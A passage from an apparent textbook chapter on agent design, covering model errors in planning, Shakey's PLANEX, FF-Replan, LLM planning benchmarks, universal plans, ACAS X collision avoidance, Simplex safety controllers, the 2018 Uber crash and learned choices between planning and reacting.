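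A similar bound holds for a task with no fixed end and a discount factor of γ. The error is at most γδ/(1 − γ)². For δ = 1% and γ = 0.9, this is 0.9 out of a possible 10. For γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing. The actual error may be much smaller, because the bound is for the case where the mistakes fall in the worst possible places and never cancel out.

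The lemma applies to a single policy, but a planner compares many, and it may overrate the one it chooses and underrate the best one. The loss from planning with the wrong model can therefore be up to twice the bound, or 3.8 out of 20 in the 20-step example.

### Why search finds the errors

Suppose a route planner's map shows a bridge that doesn't exist and omits a real one. The omission may add a few minutes to the driver's trip. The imaginary bridge is more serious because it makes some routes look very short, and the planner will choose one of these whenever it can. The planner therefore sends drivers to the imaginary bridge much more often than they would reach it by driving at random.

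The same thing happens when a model's errors are random and don't favour any plan. Suppose 100 routes take equally long, and the model's estimates have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of ten minutes. On average, the route that looks best will appear about 25 minutes faster than it really is. With ten routes the figure is about 15 minutes, and with 1,000 it is about 32. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. A more thorough search with the same model makes it worse, because the search finds more plans that the model overrates.

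Agents that learn their models are especially prone to this problem. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that a learned model only has to reproduce what is useful for its purpose, not every detail of reality. That is sensible when an agent behaves much as it did in the training data, but a search may consider sequences of actions that nobody has tried, where the missing details could matter.

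In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) try to reduce such errors in an agent whose world model is a language model. Before acting, the agent might look three steps ahead and consider four actions at each step, which requires up to 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 simulated steps. The language model predicts the result of each action and estimates how promising the final situations are. After each attempt at a task, the agent writes down short facts, such as the location of a hole in the ice. It keeps only those that would have improved its predictions during that attempt.

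In three sets of text-based tasks, this agent earned more reward than agents that searched without the facts and agents that did not search. Holt and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time and found that most of the improvement came from basing the search on learned facts. They used a version of the simulation lemma to motivate the design, but they did not measure the model error it depends on, so the lemma provides no guarantee about their agent.

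### Shakey's triangle tables

Shakey's designers could not make its model perfect, so they wrote a second program, PLANEX, to supervise the robot while it carried out a plan. Fikes and colleagues considered making a new plan after every step, which would have dealt with many surprises, but decided it would take too much computation. Instead, PLANEX reused the existing plan for as long as it could.

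For each step, PLANEX works out a kernel, the set of statements that must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. It ignores everything else, since the real state rarely matches the predicted one exactly and most differences don't matter. After each action, it checks the kernels in order, starting from the goal. For the box problem, the checks are as follows.

| Order | Kernel | What the robot does if it is true |
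|---|---|---|
| 1 | Box in R1 | Stops |
| 2 | Robot in R2; box in R2; D1 connects R1 and R2 | Pushes the box through D1 |
| 3 | Robot in R1; box in R2; D1 connects R1 and R2 | Goes through D1 |
| 4 | No kernel is true | Asks STRIPS for a new plan |

If the push fails and the box stays in R2, the second check succeeds again and the robot repeats the push. If a person carries the box into R1 first, the robot stops without doing unnecessary work. If someone moves the box to R3, no kernel is true and STRIPS has to plan again. Many statements appear in several kernels, and proving each one took a lot of computing time, so PLANEX stores the kernels in a triangular table that lets it check each statement only once.

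*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) traces on paper how the system would handle a harder task. The robot has to push three boxes together using a model that gives the wrong location for box B1, omits box B5, and lists a closed door as open.

STRIPS makes a six-step plan that starts with going to B1 and pushing it to B2. On the way, the robot bumps into B5, backs up, takes a picture, adds the box to its model and retries the step. When it doesn't find B1 in the expected place, it takes another picture and discovers that B1 is already next to B2, so it skips the push. Next it finds the closed door. No kernel is true now, so STRIPS makes a five-step detour through a third room. The detour leads back to the last step of the original plan, so PLANEX doesn't have to discard the whole plan.

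Fikes and Nilsson later pointed out two limitations of this method. PLANEX keeps using an old plan as long as it still works, even if it is no longer the quickest one. PLANEX also treats its sensor readings as correct. It doesn't allow for a sensor error making a statement appear false, and it doesn't take another reading when the result is uncertain. A wrong internal picture would therefore cause it the same trouble as it caused Schiaparelli.

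### FF-Replan and problems without a second chance

Three decades later, computers were fast enough to replan from scratch whenever something unexpected happened. In 2004, the first international competition for probabilistic planning tested programs on problems in which actions have several possible results. The winner, FF-Replan, ignored the probabilities of those results, though most of the entries used them in their calculations.

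*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes how the program turns a problem into one without chance before planning. The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely result of each action. It used FF to find a plan, followed the plan until something unexpected happened, then planned again from the new state. A later version treats every possible result as a separate action that the planner can choose. If a gripper picks up a block 75% of the time and drops it 25% of the time, the planner has two reliable actions, "pick up" and "drop".

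This later version is an extreme case of search exploiting a wrong model, because the planner can choose the outcome of each action. In one set of problems, a robot stacks blocks, and a block that it fails to pick up ends up on the table. Putting a block on the table normally takes two actions, but FF could do it in one by planning to fail at picking the block up. Yoon and colleagues think such shortcuts helped FF find plans faster, though they made the plans less accurate.

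FF-Replan still did well because replanning corrected most of its mistakes. In the block-stacking and box-moving problems of 2004, a failed action seldom did harm and the program could try again, much like the agent that needs 21 attempts for 20 steps. Yoon and colleagues also ran the later version on the problems from the 2006 competition, which FF-Replan had not entered. The later version had the highest success rate on five of the nine problem types and the second highest on the other four.

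At the same conference, Little and Thiébaux argued in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (2007) that these results reflected the competition's choice of problems. They called a problem "probabilistically interesting" if a planner that considers probabilities has an advantage over one that only replans. An important case is a problem with avoidable dead ends, which are states from which the agent can't reach the goal.

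One of their examples is a car journey across a triangular road map, where any road may give the car a flat tyre. A short route has four roads and no spare tyres, and a long one has eight roads and a spare at every stop. The car completes the short route only if it has no flat on the first three roads. If the chance of a flat is 50% on each road, that happens 12.5% of the time. The long route always succeeds. FF-Replan plans as if flats never happen or as if it could choose not to have one, so it treats both routes as safe and takes the short one. Replanning can't help once the car has a flat tyre and no spare.

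The competition results partly support this criticism. In 2004, both versions of FF-Replan failed in most trials of three types of problem with dead ends. In one of these, blocks could explode and destroy what was under them. But the later version was the only program to solve that problem in any trial, even though other entrants took the probabilities into account. In 2006, it came first in three of the five types of problem with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues found that the explosions mattered less in the newer problems, and that many of the tyre problems did not require a careful choice of route. They also credit the program's speed, which matters because a planner that reasons correctly about risk has no advantage if it runs out of time before finding a plan.

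One compromise, hindsight optimisation, draws many possible futures at random, makes a plan for each, and averages the results to choose the next action. In the tyre example, the short route would fail in most of the sampled futures, so the planner would choose the long one. The planner can no longer choose which chance outcomes occur, but the method is still somewhat too optimistic because each plan relies on outcomes that an agent could not know in advance.

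### Plans written by language models

When people say that a language-model agent "plans", they often mean that it writes a list of steps before it acts. In STRIPS terms, such a list is a valid plan only if the preconditions of each action hold when the agent reaches it and the final state satisfies the goal. A program can check both conditions if it has a formal model of the task.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) applied this check to 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks and assigning patients to hospital beds. Forty of the tasks were solvable. The models read the rules in ordinary English. Each task also had a description in PDDL, a planning language descended from STRIPS, which the models could not see. In the offline tests, the model had to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online tests,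 it carried out one action at a time and could ask for the current state at any point.

| Model | Best success rate offline | Best success rate online |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

In 89% of the failed offline plans, the model chose an action whose preconditions did not hold, so most failures came from breaking a rule rather than from valid plans that did not reach the goal. Of the successful offline plans, 83% were as short as possible.

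The models did worse online, which is surprising because an online agent could have written a full plan first and then carried it out. Instead, the agents tended to commit to one action at a time, and they asked for the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. The tests also ended an attempt after a single action with an unmet precondition, so the agents could not notice a failure and try again, which is the main advantage of acting step by step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that a more forgiving test would have favoured the online agents.

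More elaborate methods did not clearly help. Tree of Thoughts imitates a search by having a model propose several continuations and score them. It used about 22 times as much text as asking for a plan directly, and it lowered the success rate of three of the four models. The model had to judge whether each continuation was allowed and promising, so the search relied on the same faulty knowledge of the rules. A conventional breadth-first search, which had the formal rules, found a shortest plan for all 40 solvable tasks.

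The models also identified a task as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%) at the ten tasks for which no plan existed. In a small problem, a conventional search can determine whether a plan exists by examining every state the agent could reach.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without training for long reasoning because developers had designed the prompting methods for such models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026. Even in 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that the reasoning model GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, an established search program. GPT-5 did worse when they replaced the tasks' meaningful names with arbitrary ones, but its performance fell less than that of earlier models. Recognising unsolvable tasks may be a separate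 skill. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, was much better than its predecessors at stacking blocks but recognised only 27% of the unsolvable problems.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend that a separate program check each action before the agent carries it out. They had tried a second copy of the language model as a critic, but it was given the same history as the first and approved many of the same mistakes. A formal checker would catch every unmet precondition in their tasks, although they did not test whether the agents could then recover. The checker needs a correct model of the task, as STRIPS did, and nobody has written one for much of the work that people give to language-model agents.

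## Combining the designs

Planning takes time, while a fixed rule responds at once but covers only the cases its designer worked out. Many practical agents combine the two, and they differ mainly in when they plan. An agent can plan everything before the task and store the results as rules, or it can plan during the task and have a simple rule take over in an emergency. It can also react by default and plan only when its reactions seem unreliable.

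### A reaction for every situation

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a planner should write the rules for a reflex agent. An ordinary plan leads from one starting state to the goal. PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey, could recover from a surprise only if the resulting state suited some part of the current plan. To make a universal plan, the planner takes a goal but no starting state and works out a reaction for every situation it can anticipate. What the robot does then depends on how the world behaves at the time.

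His example was a robot that has to build a tower, with block A on B and B on C, while a baby knocks towers over, snatches blocks and throws them. The robot may not touch the baby or take blocks back. In a patent on the method, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, Schoppers describes the plan as a tree of goals. The robot puts A on B by lowering its arm, but three subgoals must be met first: B must be clear, the hand must be holding A, and the hand must be over B. Each subgoal has its own action and subgoals. On every cycle the robot reads its sensors, follows the tree down from the unmet goals until it finds an action whose conditions hold, and carries it out. If the baby snatches A, "holding A" becomes false and the robot goes back to picking up a block. Extra rules set the order of the goals. For instance, B has to go on C before A goes on B, because the gripper can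 lift only one block at a time.

This robot is a simple reflex agent as long as its sensors reveal everything relevant, which the example assumes.

### Ginsberg's count

Matthew Ginsberg, then a researcher at Stanford, objected in 1989 that such plans would usually be too large to store. In *Universal Planning*, he considers a robot with n yes-or-no sensors, where every combination of readings is possible, so there are 2^n situations. A universal plan must give an answer for each one, so even if the robot only has to decide whether to act, there are 2^(2^n) different plans. With three sensors, there are 8 situations and 256 plans.

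A circuit might compute a plan's answers with far fewer parts than a table, so Ginsberg also counted circuits. A gate with two inputs can be any of 16 types. In a circuit of g gates, each of the 2g gate inputs and the final output can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. There are therefore at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1) circuits. If that number is smaller than the number of plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. Solving for g gives the size that a typical plan needs.

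| Sensors | Situations | Gates for a typical plan (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 |
| 20 | 1 million | 31,000 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 15 billion |

Each extra sensor roughly doubles the size of the circuit. Ginsberg accepted that an agent could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations, and that quick approximate reactions suit activities such as walking or playing a video game. In other activities, he thought, the agent would sometimes have to stop and think. If a baby keeps knocking down someone's block tower, that person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in another room, and the right choice depends on details such as whose baby it is.

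### Structure, memory and caches

The count is correct, but it describes a plan picked at random from all possible plans. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, pointed out that the same argument would rule out vision, because a circuit that computes an arbitrary function of a million pixels would be too large to build. But useful functions have structure that lets a small circuit compute them.

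Ginsberg had suggested stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" as a hard case, since the blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 possible arrangements. In one day, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks. It worked correctly with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 possible arrangements, and its decision circuit had 152 gates. Blockhead uses five movable markers on the image. One marks the block to copy next. Another finds a block with the same letter, and a third moves to the top of whatever is piled on that block so the program can clear it. The program doesn't have to identify or locate the other blocks, so most differences among the 10^56 arrangements don't affect it.

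Blockhead is weaker evidence against Ginsberg than its 152 gates suggest. That count leaves out the visual system, which handled much of the task and in practice read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. The markers also store information from one step to the next, so Blockhead is a small model-based reflex agent and not a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense. But it shows that the number of possible situations is a poor guide to how large a program must be.

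Schoppers (1989) replied in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* that a universal plan is a kind of cache, a store of answers worked out earlier, and accepted that it takes up space in exchange for faster responses. The exchange ended in some agreement. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that cover all situations from caches that cover only some, and his objection applies to the plans.

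Five years later, Schoppers (1994) showed in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* that his universal plans for a world of N blocks grow only in proportion to N³, although that world has about N^N states. For ten blocks, N³ is a thousand and N^N is ten billion. The plans stay small because they use variables, so a single rule about "the block on top of X" replaces a separate rule for every pair of blocks.

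Jonsson and Backstrom proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) that a universal plan cannot always be small, quick to consult and certain to reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Their proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. The starting state describes a puzzle, and the agent can reach the goal only if the puzzle has a solution, so a small, fast universal plan would solve every puzzle of a given size. The result holds even for simple planning problems in which actions never undo anything and every solution is short.

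The task is easy if the agent can be either large or slow. If it can be large, it can store a table of the best action for every state. Otherwise, it can run a planner at every step, carry out the first action and discard the rest of the plan. The table and the planner compute the same agent function, but the table uses a lot of memory and the planner takes a lot of time.

Jonsson and Backstrom also noticed that an agent that replans at every step can fail to reach its goal even when each of its plans would work. Suppose a robot has to switch on a lamp, and the position of a nearby door makes no difference. When the door is open, its planner returns a plan to close the door and then switch on the lamp. When the door is closed, the plan is to open the door first. If the robot carries out only the first step before replanning, it will open and close the door forever. Always choosing a shortest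 plan prevents this, because the remaining distance to the goal then falls with every step.

### ACAS X: a plan in a table

A few numbers, such as relative height, vertical speeds and the time until they meet, are enough to describe a possible collision between two aircraft. A computer can work out the best action for every combination of these numbers in advance, and the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) uses this approach.

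Its predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), uses hand-written rules. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both figures are small, it works out what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended after a five-second delay. It picks the direction that gives more separation and the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough. Many other rules compensate for sensor errors and for pilots who don't respond as assumed.

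Pilots do not always act as the rules' designers assumed. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other crew also descended, as TCAS had told them to. The rules did not reverse the second crew's instruction, and engineers later added a rule for this case.

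*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how ACAS X replaces the rules with a table. Engineers supply a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, including a wide range of delays. They also assign a very large penalty to a near-collision and small penalties to alerting the pilots, reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb. The computer then uses dynamic programming to work backwards from the moment of a possible collision.

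A toy version with invented numbers shows the steps. Another aircraft will cross our path at a fixed height. Our aircraft gets a penalty of 100 if it is at that height when the other arrives, and a penalty of 1 for each step it spends under an instruction to climb or descend. Without an instruction, it stays at its level with probability 0.8 and drifts one level up or down with probability 0.1 each. If told to climb, it rises one level with probability 0.8, two levels with probability 0.1 and not at all with probability 0.1. The same probabilities apply to descending.

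With one step left and both aircraft at the same height, doing nothing has an average penalty of 0.8 × 100 = 80, while climbing has an average penalty of 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11. From one level above, climbing has a penalty of 1, and from two levels above there is no danger, so the penalty is 0. The computer stores the lowest average penalty for each height and uses these figures to calculate the penalties for the step before. With two steps left, climbing from the same height has an average penalty of 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.9. The results for aircraft at the same height are as follows.

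| Steps left | Cost of no alert | Cost of climbing or descending | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 11 | Alert |
| 2 | 9.0 | 2.9 | Alert |
| 3 | 2.54 | 2.18 | Alert |
| 4 | 1.98 | 2.18 | Wait |

With four steps left, waiting is better because the aircraft may drift apart by themselves, and there is still time to act if they do not. Nobody wrote a rule that says to wait. The real table also sometimes delays the alert when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, until it is clearer which one will end up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

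The full calculation may need up to 10 million states. It took about ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer in 2012 and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. Engineers can revise the system without rewriting the program by changing the model or the costs, computing a new table and loading it into the aircraft. This gives them much of the flexibility of a goal-based agent, although the aircraft only looks up answers.

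### Looking up an uncertain state

The table gives costs for known states, but noisy sensors leave the exact state uncertain. Once a second, ACAS X uses the latest measurements to update a probability distribution over the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. It then averages the stored costs over the likely states and gives the advice with the lowest average cost. This makes it a model-based reflex agent whose rules came from a planner.

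In the toy example with one step left, suppose our aircraft is either one level above the other aircraft or one level below it. Climbing costs 1 if ours is above and 81 if it is below. If the two positions are equally likely, climbing and descending both cost 41 on average, while doing nothing costs 10. Climbing becomes the best choice once the probability that our aircraft is above reaches about 89%. A program that considered only the more likely position would climb as soon as that probability passed 50%.

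Averaging in this way takes less computation than finding the best action for every belief, but the program never chooses an action in order to learn something. This is because the stored costs are calculated as if the program will know the exact state from the next step onwards. The limitation matters little for aircraft, which receive new measurements every second whatever the pilots do.

### How ACAS X compared with TCAS

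Kochenderfer and colleagues ran both systems on the same simulated encounters and on radar recordings of real ones. In these tests, 9.0% of the near-collisions that would happen without any system still occurred with TCAS, compared with 4.8% with ACAS X. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts. Alerts fell most in routine encounters where aircraft pass each other with a planned vertical gap, by 56% for gaps of 500 feet and 78% for gaps of 1,000 feet. In some situations, more than 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures that posed no collision risk.

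ACAS X did worse than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways close together, issuing 10,363 alerts compared with 7,580. The engineers had not included such approaches in the model, so the optimisation did not treat them as normal. The remedy was to model them, and a variant called ACAS Xo now has special settings for particular operations of this kind.

The later *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* found a smaller safety benefit, between 16% and 24% over the current version of TCAS when pilots follow the advice. The top of that range applies when the other aircraft broadcasts its position. The lower European figures don't mean that the system got worse, because the American and European studies used different versions of the software and different traffic models, and simulated safety figures depend heavily on the simulated traffic.

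ACAS X is now in regular use. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes it and TCAS as the two systems that satisfy Europe's requirement for collision-avoidance equipment. Researchers have compressed related tables into small neural networks, which have become a standard test for verification methods.

### A simple rule under a complex planner

Driving through a city involves too many situations for a table like this one, so a self-driving car has to do much of its planning on the road. Its planner may be slow and is usually too complicated to prove correct. Designers can protect against the planner's mistakes by putting a faster, simpler controller underneath. Brooks's robots had layers of behaviour but no planner. From the late 1980s, other roboticists added a planner on top, often with a middle layer that turned each step of the plan into routines for the fast controllers.

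*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a strict version of this idea, called Simplex. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module checks at regular intervals whether to switch to a simple backup controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller designed for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

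The decision module must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. Let R be the recovery region, a set of safe states in which the simple controller can keep the machine indefinitely if it starts there. A module that checks every T seconds can leave the complex controller in charge only if the machine is certain to stay in R for the next T seconds, whatever the complex controller does. Otherwise it must switch immediately.

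For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller might just brake as hard as it can. Let v be the car's speed, b its braking deceleration and A the greatest acceleration that the planner could command. The car can remain under the planner's control only if its distance d from the obstacle satisfies

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

The first two terms add up to the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the third is its stopping distance from the highest speed it could have reached by then. At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), with b = 7 and A = 3 metres per second squared, the required distance is 31 metres with a check every tenth of a second and 59 metres with a check every second.

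This guarantee covers any mistake by the planner, including unforeseen ones, because the formula applies however the planner chooses. But it depends on the brakes and the sensors. If rain reduces b to 5, the car needs 43 metres instead of 31, and a decision module that still uses the old figure will hand over too late. If the sensors miss the obstacle, the module won't hand over.

The assumptions about other road users are harder to choose. A pedestrian on the pavement could step into the road at any moment, and a car that always allowed for this would keep braking in ordinary traffic. Designers therefore relax the worst-case assumptions or delay the response, which weakens the guarantee.

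### The Uber crash: layers that failed together

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's sensors and software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

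The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It changed its classification of her several times, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
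| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane throughout. A tracker that kept her past positions when the label changed would have had several seconds of evidence that she was crossing. The software's predictions also depended on the type of object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, treated "other" objects as stationary, and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

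When the software finally detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did not brake. Uber had added a one-second delay, called action suppression, because false alarms had been making the car brake hard. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator could take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software would only sound a warning and begin to slow the car gradually. It did so 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

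The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how abruptly it could increase. A rough calculation from these limits and the recorded speeds shows that the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres away when it first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, so it could have stopped if it had predicted her path correctly then. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop. Full braking at that point would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour, but the restriction on abrupt braking would have kept it at about 35. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have helped only slightly, and the tracker's errors mattered more.

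Two other layers could have compensated. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars could have interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

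The operator was the only remaining safeguard, but had been watching a video on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had previously put two people in each car but had since reduced this to one.

The car's three apparent layers of protection were not independent. Uber's emergency response relied on the same tracker as its ordinary planning, so an error in the tracker disabled both. The delay was acceptable only if the operator was paying attention. Uber had switched off the factory system, which was the closest thing in the car to a Simplex safety controller because it had separate sensors and its own braking rule.

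After the crash, Uber removed the delay, kept an object's history when its classification changed, and moved its radar to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. It also ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it.

### Learning when to plan

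In Simplex, engineers calculate in advance when to switch controllers. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) train an agent to make a similar choice from experience, but the aim is to save time, and the method doesn't guarantee safety. The agent has a planner that uses A* and a reactive policy, which is a neural network that maps the current observation directly to an action. A meta-policy decides which of the two to use.

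The reactive policy learned by imitating the planner on half of the tasks, so it performs well on those but often poorly on the rest. Reacting takes one unit of time per action. A plan of k steps takes k/2 units to compute and another k to carry out, and the agent follows it to the end without observing its environment again. The meta-policy can set the plan length to short, medium or long.

The meta-policy needs a way to detect situations that the reactive policy may handle badly. Labiosa and Hanna trained four copies of the reactive network and measured the uncertainty of their combined output, since the copies tend to disagree more in unfamiliar situations. The meta-policy receives this uncertainty score, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice for each of its last four decisions. Reinforcement learning then trains it to reach the goal in as little time as possible, including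 planning time.

The five tasks were pushing boxes, fetching a key to open a door, moving a robot arm around obstacles, finding a way through a maze and steering across an open space. The table gives the average time each agent needed. The "always plans" column uses the fixed plan length that worked best for each task.

| Task | Learned choice | Always reacts | Always plans | Share of reactive choices |
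|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Open space | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

The learned choice between planning and reacting was fastest on every task. Its lead over constant planning ranged from 4% in the open space to 59% with the robot arm. Constant reacting did badly because the reactive policy often got stuck on unfamiliar tasks. Box pushing tests judgement the most, since a box pushed into the wrong corner can never be moved out. There, removing the uncertainty score raised the average time from 24.3 to 73.9, and removing the record of earlier decisions raised it to 110.7, probably because the agent could no longer tell whether it was making progress.

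Labiosa and Hanna found that agents reacted more often when planning took more computation. When they made one action in ten random (or added comparable noise to continuous movements), the share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, and long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. This shift makes sense because long plans carried out without new observations are the first to suffer when actions go wrong.

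In another experiment, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's actions while the meta-policy was training. The agent asked for plans in unfamiliar situations, and as the reactive network learned those plans, the network's uncertainty fell. By the end, the agent used only the reactive policy on the three tasks tested. It had filled the kind of cache Schoppers described, but with situations it had met, so nobody had to list them all beforehand.

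All these results depend on a planner with a perfect model of the world. This favours planning in the situations where the agent uses it most, those that the reactive policy has not seen. A learned model would probably be less accurate there too, and a search would favour plans that look good only because of the model's errors. Labiosa and Hanna cite evidence that learned models handle new situations better than reactive policies do, but their experiments don't test this. The experiments also count planning time against the agent, but the world doesn't change until the plan is ready.

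### When the world doesn't wait

In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) removed that second simplification by keeping the simulation running while an agent thinks. Their agents rescue valuable objects from simulated fires, floods and storms. At 30 frames per second, a four-second decision lets a fire spread for 120 frames. The score is the share of the objects' total value that the agent saves.

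Counting thinking time changed the ranking. In the fire scenes, an agent built on GPT-5 scored 0.73 when the scene paused while it thought and 0.35 when the scene kept changing. A conventional search method fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A simple rule-based agent barely changed, going from 0.33 to 0.35, which tied it with GPT-5. Across all three kinds of disaster, the best agent that waited for a language model before each action scored 0.25. It used GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than GPT-5 but faster.

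Zheng and colleagues' hybrid reacts and plans at the same time. A language model writes an ordered list of objects to rescue, and a fast program works through it. Meanwhile, a second process uses a language model to check whether the current action still makes sense and corrects it if not. The program discards the list and requests a new one when the scene has changed too much since the model wrote it. This agent scored 0.44.

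Part of the hybrid's lead came from extra training. Its language model had learned from 1,000 demonstrations by GPT-5, and the same training raised the ordinary GPT-3.5 agent from 0.25 to 0.35. Most of the remaining gain came from storing the list, since an agent with the list but no second process scored 0.40. The exact scores also depended on how quickly the companies' servers answered, and a faster model would lose less of its advantage.

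A stored list also kept the agent from switching targets. In one fire scene, the GPT-5 agent kept changing its target and lost time on each switch. This resembles the robot that opens and closes the door forever, but here it happened because the model gave different answers when queried again.

*When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built around committing to a plan. The agent crosses a simulated frozen lake with holes in it. A trained reactive policy moves the agent while a small language model prepares a route, which a program checks in a simulation. Once a route passes the check, the agent follows it and ignores the reactive policy. If the agent slips off, the language model guides it back to a chosen point on the route.

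On slippery maps it had not seen in training, this hybrid agent reached the goal 93% of the time, compared with 64% for the reactive policy alone. SayCan, an earlier method that queried the language model about as often but only for one step at a time, succeeded 53% of the time. On a larger map without slipping, the hybrid always succeeded, compared with 42% of the time for the language model alone.

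Gavenski and colleagues attribute the agent's success to its commitment to checked plans. The agent can correct its course when a prediction fails, so it needs only an approximate model of the lake, whereas Labiosa and Hanna assume a perfect model. Someone still had to write that approximate model by hand. The experiment shows that checking and commitment can make an unreliable planner useful. It doesn't show that these maps needed a language model, because the largest has only 64 squares and an ordinary search with the same handwritten model could find a safe route almost instantly.

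## How well each design can be predicted

The hybrid agent on the slippery lake usually reached its goal, but no one could have predicted its exact moves in advance because they depended on where it slipped. An observer may want to predict whether an agent would do the same thing again in the same circumstances, which action it will take next, or how the episode will end.

Nobody can predict the next move of the vacuum cleaner that flips a coin on clean squares, but it will almost certainly reach the other square within ten steps. A robot that takes its "coin flips" from a fixed list of numbers behaves the same way on every run, but someone who has never seen the list can't predict its next move any better than they could predict a real coin flip.

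### What the observer has to know

| Design | Needed to predict the next action |
|---|---|
| Simple reflex | The rules, their order and the current percept |
| Model-based reflex | The rules, the model, and either the stored state or the history that produced it |
| Goal-based | The stored state, the model, the goal, the time allowed for searching and the way the program breaks ties |

The short list for simple reflex agents is one reason van Zuijlen and Antunes favour deterministic memoryless policies. The current percept is not enough to predict a model-based agent. In Tiger, an agent that hears a sound from the left opens the right-hand door if it had already heard one more sound from the left than from the right. Otherwise it keeps listening. An engineer who saw only Hakuto-R's altimeter reading of about 5 kilometres would not have expected the spacecraft to behave as if it had landed.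 To predict that, the engineer also needed to know that the software had stopped using the altimeter.

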